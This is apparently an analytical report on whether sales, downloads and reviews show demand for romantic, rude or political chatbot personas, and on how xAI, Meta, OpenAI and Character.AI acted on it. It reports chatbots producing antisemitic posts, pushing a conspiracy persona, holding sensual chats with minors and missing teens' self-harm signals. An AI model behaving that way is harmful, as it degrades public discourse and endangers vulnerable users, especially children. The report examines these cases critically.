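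The download record doesn't show that people liked GPT-5.2's manner. Most first-time downloaders have little experience of an app's personality, and long-standing users who are fed up with it already have the app. If 100,000 people had not downloaded ChatGPT because of what they had heard about its tone, total downloads would have changed by less than 0.2%. ChatGPT's estimated app-store revenue fell slightly that month, to $224 million. Cancellations over tone could have contributed, but OpenAI was also expanding a cheaper subscription.

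ChatGPT was growing so fast that the effect of a dispute over its personality would be hard to see in total downloads or users. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that flattered users and faced the first protest over GPT-4o, yet downloads rose by 148% over the year, according to 9to5Mac's *Sensor Tower’s State of Mobile 2026*. By June 2026 the app had a billion monthly users, even though public opinion of AI was worsening (TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026)).

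Uninstalls, cancelled subscriptions and time spent in the app would be better measures of how existing users react to a change in personality, but they still wouldn't show why users' behavior changed. On Grok's App Store page, one reviewer praises Ani, an animated girlfriend character that led him to subscribe, while another is thinking of leaving because the app keeps freezing on his iPad. If both changed how much they used the app in the same week, usage figures would combine a reaction to personality with a reaction to a bug.

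### One-star reviews about a defence contract

ChatGPT's biggest documented surge of bad reviews was a reaction to a military deal, not to how it talks. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would supply AI to the Pentagon, after Anthropic had refused the terms. The next day, one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% and US uninstalls rose by 295%, according to the market-research firm Sensor Tower (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*).

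The surge in one-star reviews was real, but the percentages make it sound bigger than it was because it started from a very low number for an app with so many users. Lee reports that ChatGPT's one-star reviews doubled again on the Sunday and rose by 480% on the Monday, to just over 5,000. Those figures imply that it had received only about 50 on the Friday and 430 on the Saturday.

Fewer people changed what they did. US downloads rose by 14% on the Friday, then fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, which left them only about 6% below Thursday's level. Daily US users were down by about 2% on the previous week. Worldwide, daily use rose on the Monday.

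In response to the wider backlash, Altman admitted that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and said it would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens (eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*).

On Tuesday 3 March, the day after the 5,000 one-star reviews, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant, the model that was supposed to be less preachy. The reviews followed news of the contract and came much too late to affect the model's training. Someone who had only a chart of star ratings and a list of model releases could wrongly conclude that angry reviews had forced OpenAI to fix ChatGPT's personality.

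The same dispute may also have distorted Claude's ratings. Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the US that Saturday, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Claude reviews that Hossain and colleagues studied date from March to May, so they probably include many from people who downloaded the app around then. Claude had the lowest average rating of the six apps, 3.19 stars, and the highest share of negative reviews, nearly 48%. But its most distinctive problem was sign-in, where reviewers objected to having to verify a phone number. In the group of reviews that discussed Claude by name, 78% were positive. The low average is therefore weak evidence of whether people like Claude's character. Sign-in doesn't fully explain it, though, because Claude's reviews were more likely than ChatGPT's to be negative even after the researchers adjusted for topic.

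### What developers say they listened to

When OpenAI has explained changes to ChatGPT's manner, it has usually cited "feedback" without mentioning store ratings. No documented change to the character of ChatGPT or Replika has been explicitly linked to star ratings.

Store reviews could still have been part of the "feedback". Both stores let developers reply to reviews, and Apple encourages developers to mention fixes for old complaints in release notes, so a company may well have staff who read reviews every day. If those staff pass on a complaint that users are also making on Reddit, outsiders can't tell which source the company acted on.

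A developer could separate the two by counting the reviews that mention tone each week, by country and language, and comparing the counts before and after a change of model. This would be most useful for learning about users who never post on X or Reddit in English. Google automatically translates reviews for developers, so staff who don't read Japanese can still read a Japanese user's complaint that ChatGPT sounds stilted, as long as they look at the reviews as well as the 4.8 rating.

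## What companion apps earn from romantic and edgier personas

Companion apps sell little besides characters to talk to, so their revenue should be a better guide than ChatGPT's to which personalities people will pay for. Some of these characters are edgier than mainstream assistants, meaning more sexual, insulting or politically provocative. Nearly all the sales data are about romantic and sexual characters.

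### Half the money from a third of the downloads

Appfigures counted $162.8 million in spending on 214 romantic and sexual companion apps in the first half of 2026. General companion apps took in $164.8 million from nearly twice as many downloads, so the romantic and sexual apps earned almost twice as much per download.

TechCrunch (2025) reported that Appfigures had found 337 companion apps with revenue, which together made $82 million in the first half of 2025. The two categories for 2026 total $327.6 million, four times as much, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The earlier count put every app with ready-made or user-made characters into one group, while the later one splits companions in two and may include apps that the earlier one left out. Indicator gives a different total of almost 500 companion apps. Still, the market has very probably grown. DatingNews (2026) cites a Sensor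 Tower estimate that time spent on companion apps more than doubled in the first half of 2026.

Most of these apps earn very little. In the 2025 data, the top 10% of apps earned 89% of the revenue. If that share held for the first half of the year, about 34 apps earned an average of $2.1 million each, and the other 303 earned about $30,000 each. Even these figures overstate how well such apps do, because Appfigures didn't count those that launched since 2022 and disappeared after failing to find customers.

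The word "girlfriend" appeared in the names of 17% of the active apps, which is evidence of what developers thought would sell. Most of them didn't sell much, but a few did well. Linky AI, which advertised digital girlfriends that look like "a friend, colleague, or ex", made $700,000 in a month, according to Indicator.

### What revenue per download leaves out

TechCrunch put companion apps' revenue per download at $1.18 for 2025 so far, up from $0.52 in 2024. But the same article gives 60 million downloads for the first half of the year, and dividing first-half revenue of $82 million by that number gives $1.37. The published figure may cover a slightly different period or exclude the app stores' fees. The article's full-year revenue forecast is "over $120 million", although repeating the first half would give $164 million. These gaps are too small to affect a twofold difference between categories,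 but they are a reason to ignore differences of a few cents.

A bigger problem is that the people who pay in a given month are mostly not the people who download the app that month. Suppose an app has 10,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month, and 100,000 new downloads a month, so it earns $1 per download. If it stops advertising and downloads fall to 50,000, it earns $2 per download, even though nobody is paying more or likes the character better. Nelson (2026), in *ChatGPT at 3*, an Appfigures analysis of chatbot revenue, calls revenue per download "directional arithmetic" for this reason.

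Companion apps can buy a lot of downloads through advertising. Insightrackr (2026), which sells advertising data, links a jump in MingloTalk's downloads in June 2026 to a single advertising network that carried 88% of MingloTalk's tracked ad traffic. An app with high revenue per download may also spend a lot on advertising for each download, and these revenue figures don't subtract that spending.

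Sales tactics also affect revenue per download. Replika's reviewers complained that it had started sexual conversations and then asked them to pay to continue. An app that does this could earn more than one with a better-liked character and a generous free version. So the twofold gap shows that romantic apps are better at getting money from the people who install them. People quite likely also value romance more than other companionship, but the gap doesn't prove it.

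### Beyond the app stores, and beside ChatGPT

App-store revenue figures miss companion services that people use on the web. An early ranking of AI websites by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz included the uncensored companions JanitorAI, SpicyChat and CrushOn. Apple and Google restrict sexual content in their stores, so the most explicit services have good reason to stay out. These figures may therefore understate demand for sexual personas more than demand for friendly ones.

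The figures also exclude people who use a companion app without paying and people who use a general assistant as a companion. Some of the roughly 800,000 people who still used GPT-4o daily in early 2026 wanted a companion. If a quarter of those users did, and each paid $20 a month, they would have spent $24 million in six months, and no count of companion apps includes that money.

General assistants still earn far more than companion apps. ChatGPT's mobile app made $1.35 billion in the first seven months of 2025, or about $193 million a month, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Mobile App Revenue Increases Sixfold Since 2024* (2025). The companion apps Appfigures counted made about $14 million a month combined. Nelson estimates that people spent $301 million on ChatGPT in April 2026, nearly as much as they spent on romantic and general companions combined in six months. Claude's app, a work-oriented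 assistant, made $156 million from January to April, about as much as 214 romantic apps made in six months.

Companion apps don't clearly earn more per download either. ChatGPT made $4.18 per download in April 2025, about three times the companion apps' average for that year, even using the higher figure of $1.37. The romantic apps of 2026 may have narrowed this gap. The comparison is also unfair, because it sets the market leader against an average of hundreds of apps, most of which hardly sell.

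### Grok's two launches in July 2025

Companion apps and assistants differ in too many ways to show what a persona adds. In July 2025 Elon Musk's xAI came closer to testing this when it launched a better model and a set of companions in the same app within five days. Grok 4, the new model, came out late on 9 July. The companions followed on 14 July, led by Ani, the animated girlfriend, and available only to subscribers who paid at least $30 a month. BusinessGhana carried Appfigures' daily estimates for iPhones and iPads:

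| Launch | Measure | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Daily revenue | $99,000 | $419,000 | $320,000 |
| Grok 4 | Daily downloads | 52,000 | 197,000 | 145,000 |
| Companions | Daily revenue | $310,000 | $337,000 | $27,000 |
| Companions | Daily downloads | About 122,000 | 171,000 | About 49,000 |

Downloads rose 40% the day after the companions launched, but revenue rose only 9%. That was about 55 cents of extra revenue per extra download, compared with $2.21 after Grok 4's release. Judging by these figures, the companions attracted many curious people but few new customers, while Grok 4 attracted both curious people and new customers.

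The comparison is unfair to the companions, partly because xAI introduced a $300-a-month plan with Grok 4 but no new plan with the companions. About 1,070 people buying that plan on 11 July would account for the entire $320,000 increase, so some of the apparent demand for a cleverer model may have come from a small group who wanted the most expensive plan, whatever it offered.

Grok 4 launched the week before the companions, and anyone who had already subscribed for it got the companions without paying again. A fan of both would therefore appear in the table only as a Grok 4 customer. The companions may have persuaded some of these people to keep their subscriptions, but a renewal in August would not be included in revenue for 15 July.

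The estimate also depends on the baseline. Revenue fell from a peak of $419,000 on 11 July to $310,000 on 14 July, or about 9.5% a day. At that rate, it would have been about $280,000 on 15 July. Measured against that figure, the companions added $57,000, or 20%, instead of $27,000. But the fall might have stopped anyway, and the companions launched on 14 July, so that day's revenue may already include some that they brought in. One day of data after the launch is not enough to choose between these estimates.

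The paywall probably put off some people who would have tried Ani for free, but it also made anyone who badly wanted her pay at once, so it could have raised or lowered early revenue. Many people installed the app and few seem to have subscribed, which suggests that far more people had heard of Ani than were ready to pay for her right away. It doesn't show that a more capable model is worth ten times as much as a romantic companion.

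Monthly figures don't separate the effects of the launches either. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore and Zhao, 2025) reports that Grok's mobile use rose by nearly 40% in July and mentions both launches, adding that Ani was particularly popular. *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* (Ariel, 2025) credits the growth from June to August to the model, the characters, the video generator Imagine and Musk's constant promotion of all three. A month later, *Grok's Mobile Revenue Rose 119% in Q3* (Appfigures, 2025) singled out Imagine. These explanations are analysts' judgements, since app-store receipts don't record which feature made someone subscribe.

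### Grok after its summer of launches

Grok's app went on earning more, although the published estimates don't all treat the app stores' fees in the same way. The figures for summer 2025 come from Ariel, the one for December from Appfigures' *X's Revenue Doubled When It Split Grok Into Its Own App* (2026), the one for January from Appfigures' *Grok Earned Almost as Much as ChatGPT in Its First Year* (2026), and the one for April from Nelson:

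| Month | Grok's mobile revenue | App stores' fees |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $2.6 million | Deducted |
| August 2025 | $6.8 million | Deducted |
| December 2025 | $17 million | Included |
| January 2026 | $17 million | Deducted |
| April 2026 | $39 million | Probably included |

If the app stores kept 30%, the April figure would be about $27 million after fees, still about 60% above January's. But over the same three months, downloads fell from more than 20 million to about 8.3 million, according to AppMagic figures reported by Social Media Today. Revenue per download would then have almost quadrupled, more because downloads fell than because revenue rose.

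The January peak coincided with a craze for using Grok to make sexualised images of people without their consent. X then restricted some of Grok's functions to paying users, which may have reduced downloads and increased revenue. The episode is evidence of demand for a tool that makes sexual images, but people who want fake nude pictures may not care whether the chatbot is flirtatious, rude or polite.

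Grok also grew, from 89 million monthly users at the end of 2025 to 117 million three months later, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). The figures come from a stock-market filing by SpaceX, which had bought xAI. Only 1.9 million people, or 1.6% of users, had a Grok subscription, while roughly 5% of ChatGPT users paid in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Another 4.4 million paid for X Premium, which also gives access to Grok (Social Media Today, 2026). Counting them all as Grok customers would raise the share to 5.4%, but some people buy X Premium for other reasons, so the true share must be somewhere between the two figures.

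By the autumn of 2026, the part of Grok that SpaceX was boasting about was Grok Bot, an agent unrelated to companionship. Released in August, it browses websites, drafts emails and processes invoices. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that it had 800,000 paid weekly users in October, twice as many as in September, and that businesses were its fastest-growing group of customers. The company's AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, but much of the growth came from renting computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, so that revenue is not proof that people want an edgy chatbot.

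### Little evidence on rude and political personas

Rude and political characters have no category of their own in the app stores, and people rarely buy them separately. xAI's companions included a snarky 3D fox as well as Ani, but one subscription covered both, so the sales figures don't show how many subscribers came for each character.

Grok's antisemitic posts were the nearest thing to a sales test of political provocation, though an accidental one. They came just before the launch of Grok 4, and revenue then rose sharply. The rise doesn't show whether the posts helped or hurt sales, because nobody knows how much Grok 4 would have earned without them. MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns* therefore goes too far in concluding that they did not hurt revenue. If the scandal had cost xAI $50,000 a day and the new model had brought in $370,000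 a day, daily revenue would still have risen by $320,000. The posts could equally have attracted customers who liked them or were curious because of the publicity.

In October 2025, Appfigures considered politics a plausible explanation for Grok's growth but thought its features also contributed. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* (2026) found that 82% of Grok's weekly US users were male in February 2026, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. The share of Grok users who also used X fell from 63% to 46% over about three quarters, so Grok was increasingly reaching people outside Musk's social network. This makes it less likely that loyalty to Musk or his politics explains most of the growth, though people can share his politics without using X.

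The distinction between rude and romantic personas matters because they can require opposite changes to a model. Some male characters in MingloTalk's advertisements say things like "Don't forget to rest", while others rely on conflict and romantic tension. A developer who copied the tender characters would make a model warmer, while one who copied Grok's provocations would make it harsher, and both could claim to be following the demand for edgier AI.

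### What a competitor can infer

A company such as OpenAI or Google could reasonably conclude that a minority of people will pay for a romantic character, that a well-publicised one will bring in downloads, and that entering this market is risky because most companion apps earn next to nothing. It would learn much less about how its own assistant should talk by default.

People who install a girlfriend app have already chosen that kind of conversation, while people who open an assistant may want help with a tax return. Suppose an assistant has a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and a flirtatious default attracts 20,000 more. The company's revenue still falls if more than 2% of the original million leave. Companion app sales might help the company estimate how many subscribers it would gain, but not how many it would lose, because people who would hate a flirtatious assistant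 don't download AI girlfriends.

An optional character would avoid most of that loss, so high companion sales are a better argument for adding a setting than for changing the default. Even then, some of the 20,000 might be existing subscribers who would have paid anyway, a problem xAI's companions also had. To find out what the character earned, the company would need to compare renewals between people who were offered it and people who weren't.

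High revenue also doesn't guarantee a profit. The top tenth of Grok's US users by time spent averaged nearly two hours a day in early 2026, twice as long as three quarters earlier. Under a flat subscription, each extra hour uses more computing power but brings in no more revenue unless it keeps someone from cancelling. Musk said in November that serving Grok Bot had cost too much relative to its revenue. An agent uses more computing power than a chat, but a devoted companion user could also cost far more to serve than an occasional user who pays the same.

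Claude's sales are at least as relevant to a competitor as Ani's. People spent $76 million on Claude's app in April 2026, almost twice as much as on Grok's. In the autumn, *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (非凡产研, 2026) put Claude at 8% of ChatGPT's users and 21.8% of its app revenue. By then, according to *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026), Claude was the eighth-highest-earning app in the world and ChatGPT the highest. These sales show that an app can earn more than Grok's without offering a romantic companion. They don't prove that people prefer a polite assistant, because Claude's customers may be paying for its programming ability and merely tolerating its manner.

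## How companies have acted on demand for edgier personas

Some companies have made their chatbots edgier, even though sales of AI girlfriends are a poor guide to how a general assistant should talk. xAI made Grok more politically provocative, Meta let its characters flirt, and OpenAI promised erotica for adults. Character.AI kept its filter on sexual content, although users spent years asking the company to remove it. In most of these cases, it is hard to tell whether the company was acting on consumer demand or on its chief executive's own taste.

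### xAI and complaints that Grok was "woke"

xAI launched Grok in November 2023 as a chatbot with a "rebellious streak" that would answer "spicy questions" other systems refused. Its politics disappointed some of the people this pitch attracted. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, Elon Musk and his fans often found its answers too "woke". They complained on X, where Grok replies to users in public, and Musk sometimes promised a fix on the spot.

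In June 2025 a user objected to Grok's statement that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he would fix it. By 6 July xAI had instructed Grok in its system prompt to give "politically incorrect" answers. With the May prompt, Grok had declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it lacked neutral statistics. With the July prompt, it answered that the data suggested the left had been.

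In another case, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of his own main worries (WVPE, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025).

In September 2025 the New York Times published a test of how far such fixes had shifted Grok overall. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and repeated them with each of the system prompts they tested, which xAI had used at different times. They examined thousands of answers, so a few odd ones are unlikely to explain the results.

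By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of the questions (at least 21) had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy. Answers to about a third (roughly 14) had moved to the left, mainly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. xAI had not promised a shift to the left on abortion. An instruction like "be politically incorrect" affects many topics at once, and the person who writes it can't foresee how it will change the model's answers on each of them.

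xAI also sells a version of Grok to businesses that runs without these prompts. On the same questions it gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is the best evidence that the public version's slant came from editorial decisions and not from the underlying model. xAI evidently wrote other provocations on purpose too. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that Grok's website was exposing the instructions for its characters, including one whose job was to convince users that "a secret global cabal" controls the world.

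The July prompt soon backfired with the antisemitic "MechaHitler" posts, in which Grok also praised Hitler as an effective leader. xAI then changed the prompt several times in quick succession:

| July 2025 | Change to Grok's prompt |
|---|---|
| By the 6th | xAI tells Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers |
| After the antisemitic posts | xAI apologises and withdraws the instruction |
| The 11th | xAI tells Grok to be more independent and not to "blindly trust" mainstream media |
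| The 15th | xAI restores an earlier prompt that allows "politically incorrect" answers |

One of the worst scandals any chatbot has caused kept the instruction out of Grok's prompt for little more than a week. Grok's answers continued to move to the right during that time. On 8 July it said that there were "potentially infinite" genders, and on 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

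Musk explicitly linked these changes to complaints by announcing the fixes in reply to people who had complained. This is much weaker evidence of customer demand, because Musk was one of the complainants and the new answers tended to match his views. Complaints from the other side had less effect. On 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that people were objecting to an instruction to treat media viewpoints as biased. Three days later, xAI gave Grok another instruction to distrust the media. A company following its users in general would have had to weigh both groups' complaints.

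People also ask Grok for fairly ordinary things. For *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues collected 41,735 public exchanges with Grok on X between August and November 2025. About 51% were requests for information, 21.7% for fact checks, 12.8% for opinions and advice, and 12.4% for creative work. Some people request fact checks to use in an argument, and the researchers found Grok acting as users' advocate or adversary in disputes. The sample also excludes private chats in the app, where people talk to the romantic character Ani. Still, most of these users seem to have wanted an answer more than a provocation. xAI's own growth figures don't show otherwise, because they don't separate the effect of new models from that of new characters.

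### Meta's "boring" chatbots

At Meta, the pressure came from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and concerned sex and romance more than politics. In a Reuters report quoted by Common Dreams, two people said he scolded product managers in 2024 for being too cautious about digital companions and was unhappy that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on the report.

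Documents from a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico became public in January 2026. One, a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, records that Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier conversation on topics like sex". He thought Meta should present this as "choice and non-censorship", according to the Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. In messages from the following month, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots and that staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s could use.

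Meta disputes what the documents show. Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026) reproduces spokesman Andy Stone's objection that a document in the Reuters story contradicts its headline, which claimed that Zuckerberg had "blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors". He has a point, because in a February 2024 message quoted by DZRH, an employee relayed that Zuckerberg wanted to block "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from creating under-age romantic characters. But blocking explicit conversations still left a lot of room for romantic ones that most parents would not want their children to have.

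In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would talk about sex even when the user was underage. According to Fortune (2025), Meta called the newspaper's test "manufactured" but changed the chatbots. Fortune also reports that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content.

On 14 August 2025 Reuters revealed Meta's internal chatbot rules, a document of about 200 pages called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" (Global News, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and, after Reuters asked about it, removed the passages on romance with children (Horwitz (2025), in *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports*). People who had worked on the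 chatbots told Reuters that the rules reflected the company's emphasis on engagement.

Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and demanded every draft of the rules by 19 September (Hawley, 2025, *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*). Senator Ed Markey, who had warned Meta about chatbots and minors in 2023, published a letter urging the company to keep minors away from chatbots altogether. Forty-four state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies to say they were "uniformly revolted" (*Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users*).

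Within weeks Meta stopped its chatbots from discussing romance or self-harm with teenagers. It also limited teenagers to characters for education and creativity, blocking their access to characters called "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl". A spokeswoman, Stephanie Otway, admitted that the old guidelines had been inadequate and called the new rules interim (The Decoder (2025)).

The evidence that press coverage made Meta tighten its rules is very strong, because Meta deleted the exact passages Reuters had asked about and had left them in place until then. The evidence that demand made Meta loosen the rules is less direct. Several independent accounts agree that Zuckerberg wanted livelier chatbots, and Meta had tuned another social chat model specifically to increase engagement. But "boring" was Zuckerberg's own verdict, and nobody has published a survey or a set of complaints in which users asked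 for romance. Meta seems to have acted on demand it expected, and the evidence only suggests a link to anything the public had said.

### OpenAI's plan for adult conversations

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. He linked the plan to users' dissatisfaction, writing that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems, and that OpenAI wanted to "treat adult users like adults". His explanation fits the "Code Orange" that Nick Turley declared inside the company that month over the new, safer model.

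OpenAI had already written in the first version of its Model Spec, in May 2024, that it was exploring whether it could offer sexual content in age-appropriate settings. The anger over GPT-5 and the launch of Grok's companions came later, so neither can have given OpenAI the idea, although either may have made it more attractive.

The feature never arrived. OpenAI moved the date from December to the first quarter of 2026, and in March it shelved the plan with no new date. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, describes several obstacles:

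- OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to reverse this safely. Models trained on sexual material also wrote about incest and bestiality, and the engineers struggled to filter this out.
- The company's advisers warned that explicit conversations could create unhealthy attachments. One spoke of a "sexy suicide coach".
- Some employees doubted that the work served OpenAI's mission.
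- Some investors thought that the feature put the company's reputation at risk for a "relatively small upside".
- The system that estimates users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time.

The investors' estimate agrees with the sales figures for romantic and sexual apps, which are small beside ChatGPT's.

A 10% error rate in the age check is worse than it may sound. If a million people used the check, 100,000 of them were under 18, and the system was wrong about one person in ten in both groups, it would let in 10,000 minors and lock out 90,000 adults. OpenAI could make the system more cautious by having it treat anyone it is unsure about as a minor. If this cut the number of minors let in to 2,000, it might raise the number of adults locked out to 200,000. Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely* reports that adults already objected to being taken for minors after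 the age estimates began in January 2026. They could correct the error through an outside identity-checking company, but people who want private conversations about sex may be the least willing to show identification.

OpenAI itself told the Financial Times that it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before it decided. It also said it was concentrating on other products, the reason it had just given for closing its video app Sora, according to TechSpot. Both explanations may be true, and outsiders can't tell which obstacle was decisive. By September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, and ChatGPT was still refusing requests for erotica (Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026)).

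Demand for adult conversations thus moved OpenAI to make an announcement, and other pressures stopped the announcement from becoming a product.

### Test scores that fell without a known reason

Some of OpenAI's test results from 2026 could support the view that it was quietly loosening ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for an August update, gives scores on difficult prompts, where 1 means that the model never broke the rules. On sexual content, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.914, or 86 failures per thousand prompts, while the model it replaced had scored 0.970, or 30 failures per thousand. OpenAI treats the drop as real.

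The same document is also the best evidence against the theory. OpenAI tested the model without the filter it added to the product to stop graphic erotica from reaching users. A company trying to satisfy demand for erotica would be unlikely to add such a filter. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller model released on the same day, scored 0.974, about the same as the old model.

On tests of sexual content for users under 18, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.984 in August, and its successor, GPT-6 Luna, reportedly scored 0.904 in October. If the scores are comparable, failures rose from 16 per thousand to 96. But OpenAI warned in August that scores from different documents are generally not comparable, and it may have changed what counts as a pass. In August it listed these tests as "Disallowed Content for Users Under-18", while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a section called "Safe Completions for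 Users Under 18". No evidence connects the lower score with demand, and OpenAI has promised stricter limits for teenagers.

In August 2026, Graham Barlow wrote in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* that ChatGPT had begun to swear in casual conversation before he had used the same word himself. He said his colleagues and some Reddit users had noticed it too. Barlow noticed the change two weeks after the GPT-5.6 update, which may have caused it. The timing is the only evidence so far, and linking the swearing to demand would require some sign that users had asked for it or that OpenAI had intended it.

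### Character.AI and its filter

Character.AI lets people create characters and talk to them, but it filters out explicit sexual content. Users have campaigned against the filter since the service's early days, and tens of thousands signed a petition to remove it. They complained that it interrupted violent or emotional scenes as well as sexual ones, and some moved to uncensored rivals. The company adjusted the filter at times but kept the ban on explicit sexual content.

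Character.AI refused to meet this demand despite customer complaints and competition, which is evidence that companion companies don't always do what their most devoted users want. It had plausible commercial reasons to refuse, since it depended on app stores and many of its users were young.

Character.AI faced lawsuits despite its filter. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, alleging that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship, and other families sued later. In December 2024 Character.AI introduced a separate, more conservative model for teenagers. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, then completed the ban in late November.

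The company cited news reports and regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter in the chats as reasons for the ban. It said less about the lawsuits, which probably mattered at least as much. Users campaigned for a long time without getting the filter removed, while a much smaller number of journalists, officials and bereaved parents changed the product for every teenager who used it.

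### Rules that apply to some kinds of edginess

The limits on these companies are tightest for sexual content and minors. Apple's App Store rules forbid "overtly sexual or pornographic material", and Google has similar rules. A company that breaks these rules risks losing its main route to phone users, which matters much more for ChatGPT than for a service used in a web browser. But a character can flirt, insult and provoke without being pornographic, and Grok's app, which includes the character Ani, is in the App Store.

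Laws on companion chatbots follow the same pattern. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images for these users. People harmed by a violation can sue. These requirements would not have affected Grok's answers about political violence, and American law gives companies wide freedom to publish political opinions, including offensive ones. This may partly explain why xAI could bring back its "politically incorrect" prompt within days, while Meta had to give up its rules allowing romantic chats with children.

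Lawsuits affect even companies that no specific law covers. By March 2026 at least eight suits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and OpenAI had told investors that the suits were among the main risks to its business. A suit over a death can also force a company to hand over internal documents, as New Mexico's case against Meta did. Executives who know this have a reason to be careful about what they ask for and what they write down.

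Business customers also discourage edgy personas, since a bank does not want a chatbot that flirts with its clients or praises Hitler. OpenAI was trying to win such customers when it dropped its plans for adult content. But business customers have limited influence on the public product, because a company can sell them a separate version. xAI sold them a neutral Grok and kept the provocative one for X.

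Developers' own written standards matter too, although the developer can rewrite them. OpenAI's Model Spec says the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them". Anthropic's constitution says Claude should be engaging only in the way that "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is, someone people return to because they benefit, not out of compulsion. A companion that sulks when the user wants to log off would fail this test.

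Neither document rules out an edgy manner in itself. The constitution, for example, allows users to ask Claude for crude language or harsh criticism. Both documents object to a manner that works against the user, and a rude chatbot may do this less than a sweet one. The standards are also useful only to the extent that the company is willing to follow them. Meta's *Content Risk Standards* was also a written standard, approved by the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff, and it permitted what the public found intolerable.

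### Adult choice and protection

One argument for letting adults have explicit chats with ChatGPT is that they can already read erotic novels and watch pornography. A ban treats all adults as vulnerable to protect a minority. It may not protect that minority either, because people who want explicit chats can go to smaller companies that attract less scrutiny and may take less care.

The main reply is that a chatbot differs from a novel. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor quoted in Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), distinguishes between a platform that lets a user post troubling content and one that produces it. A chatbot also adapts to the person it is talking to, and its maker may earn more if that person becomes attached. Some adults are vulnerable to this too. A man from New Jersey, who would have passed an age check, died on his way to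 New York to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot. A researcher commenting in Tech Policy Press calls his death avoidable and predictable.

Both sides accept that children need more protection, but the existing protection doesn't work well. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI automatically gives users this version if they state an age in that range or its system estimates that they are under 18 (OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). The non-profit Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, before and after the launch. Testers posing as teenagers talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for up to an hour without ChatGPT alerting the linked parent (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*).

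Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the new version also did not behave very differently from the old one in acting like a teenager's friend (Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). OpenAI's figures from shortly before the launch are consistent with this. On tests of emotional reliance for under-18s, its August models scored 0.921 and 0.927, against 0.937 for the previous one, a difference too small to mean much. The tests use deliberately hard cases, so they don't show how often the problem occurs. But they suggest that OpenAI had made more progress on dangerous challenges and eating disorders, where scores rose clearly, than on emotional reliance.

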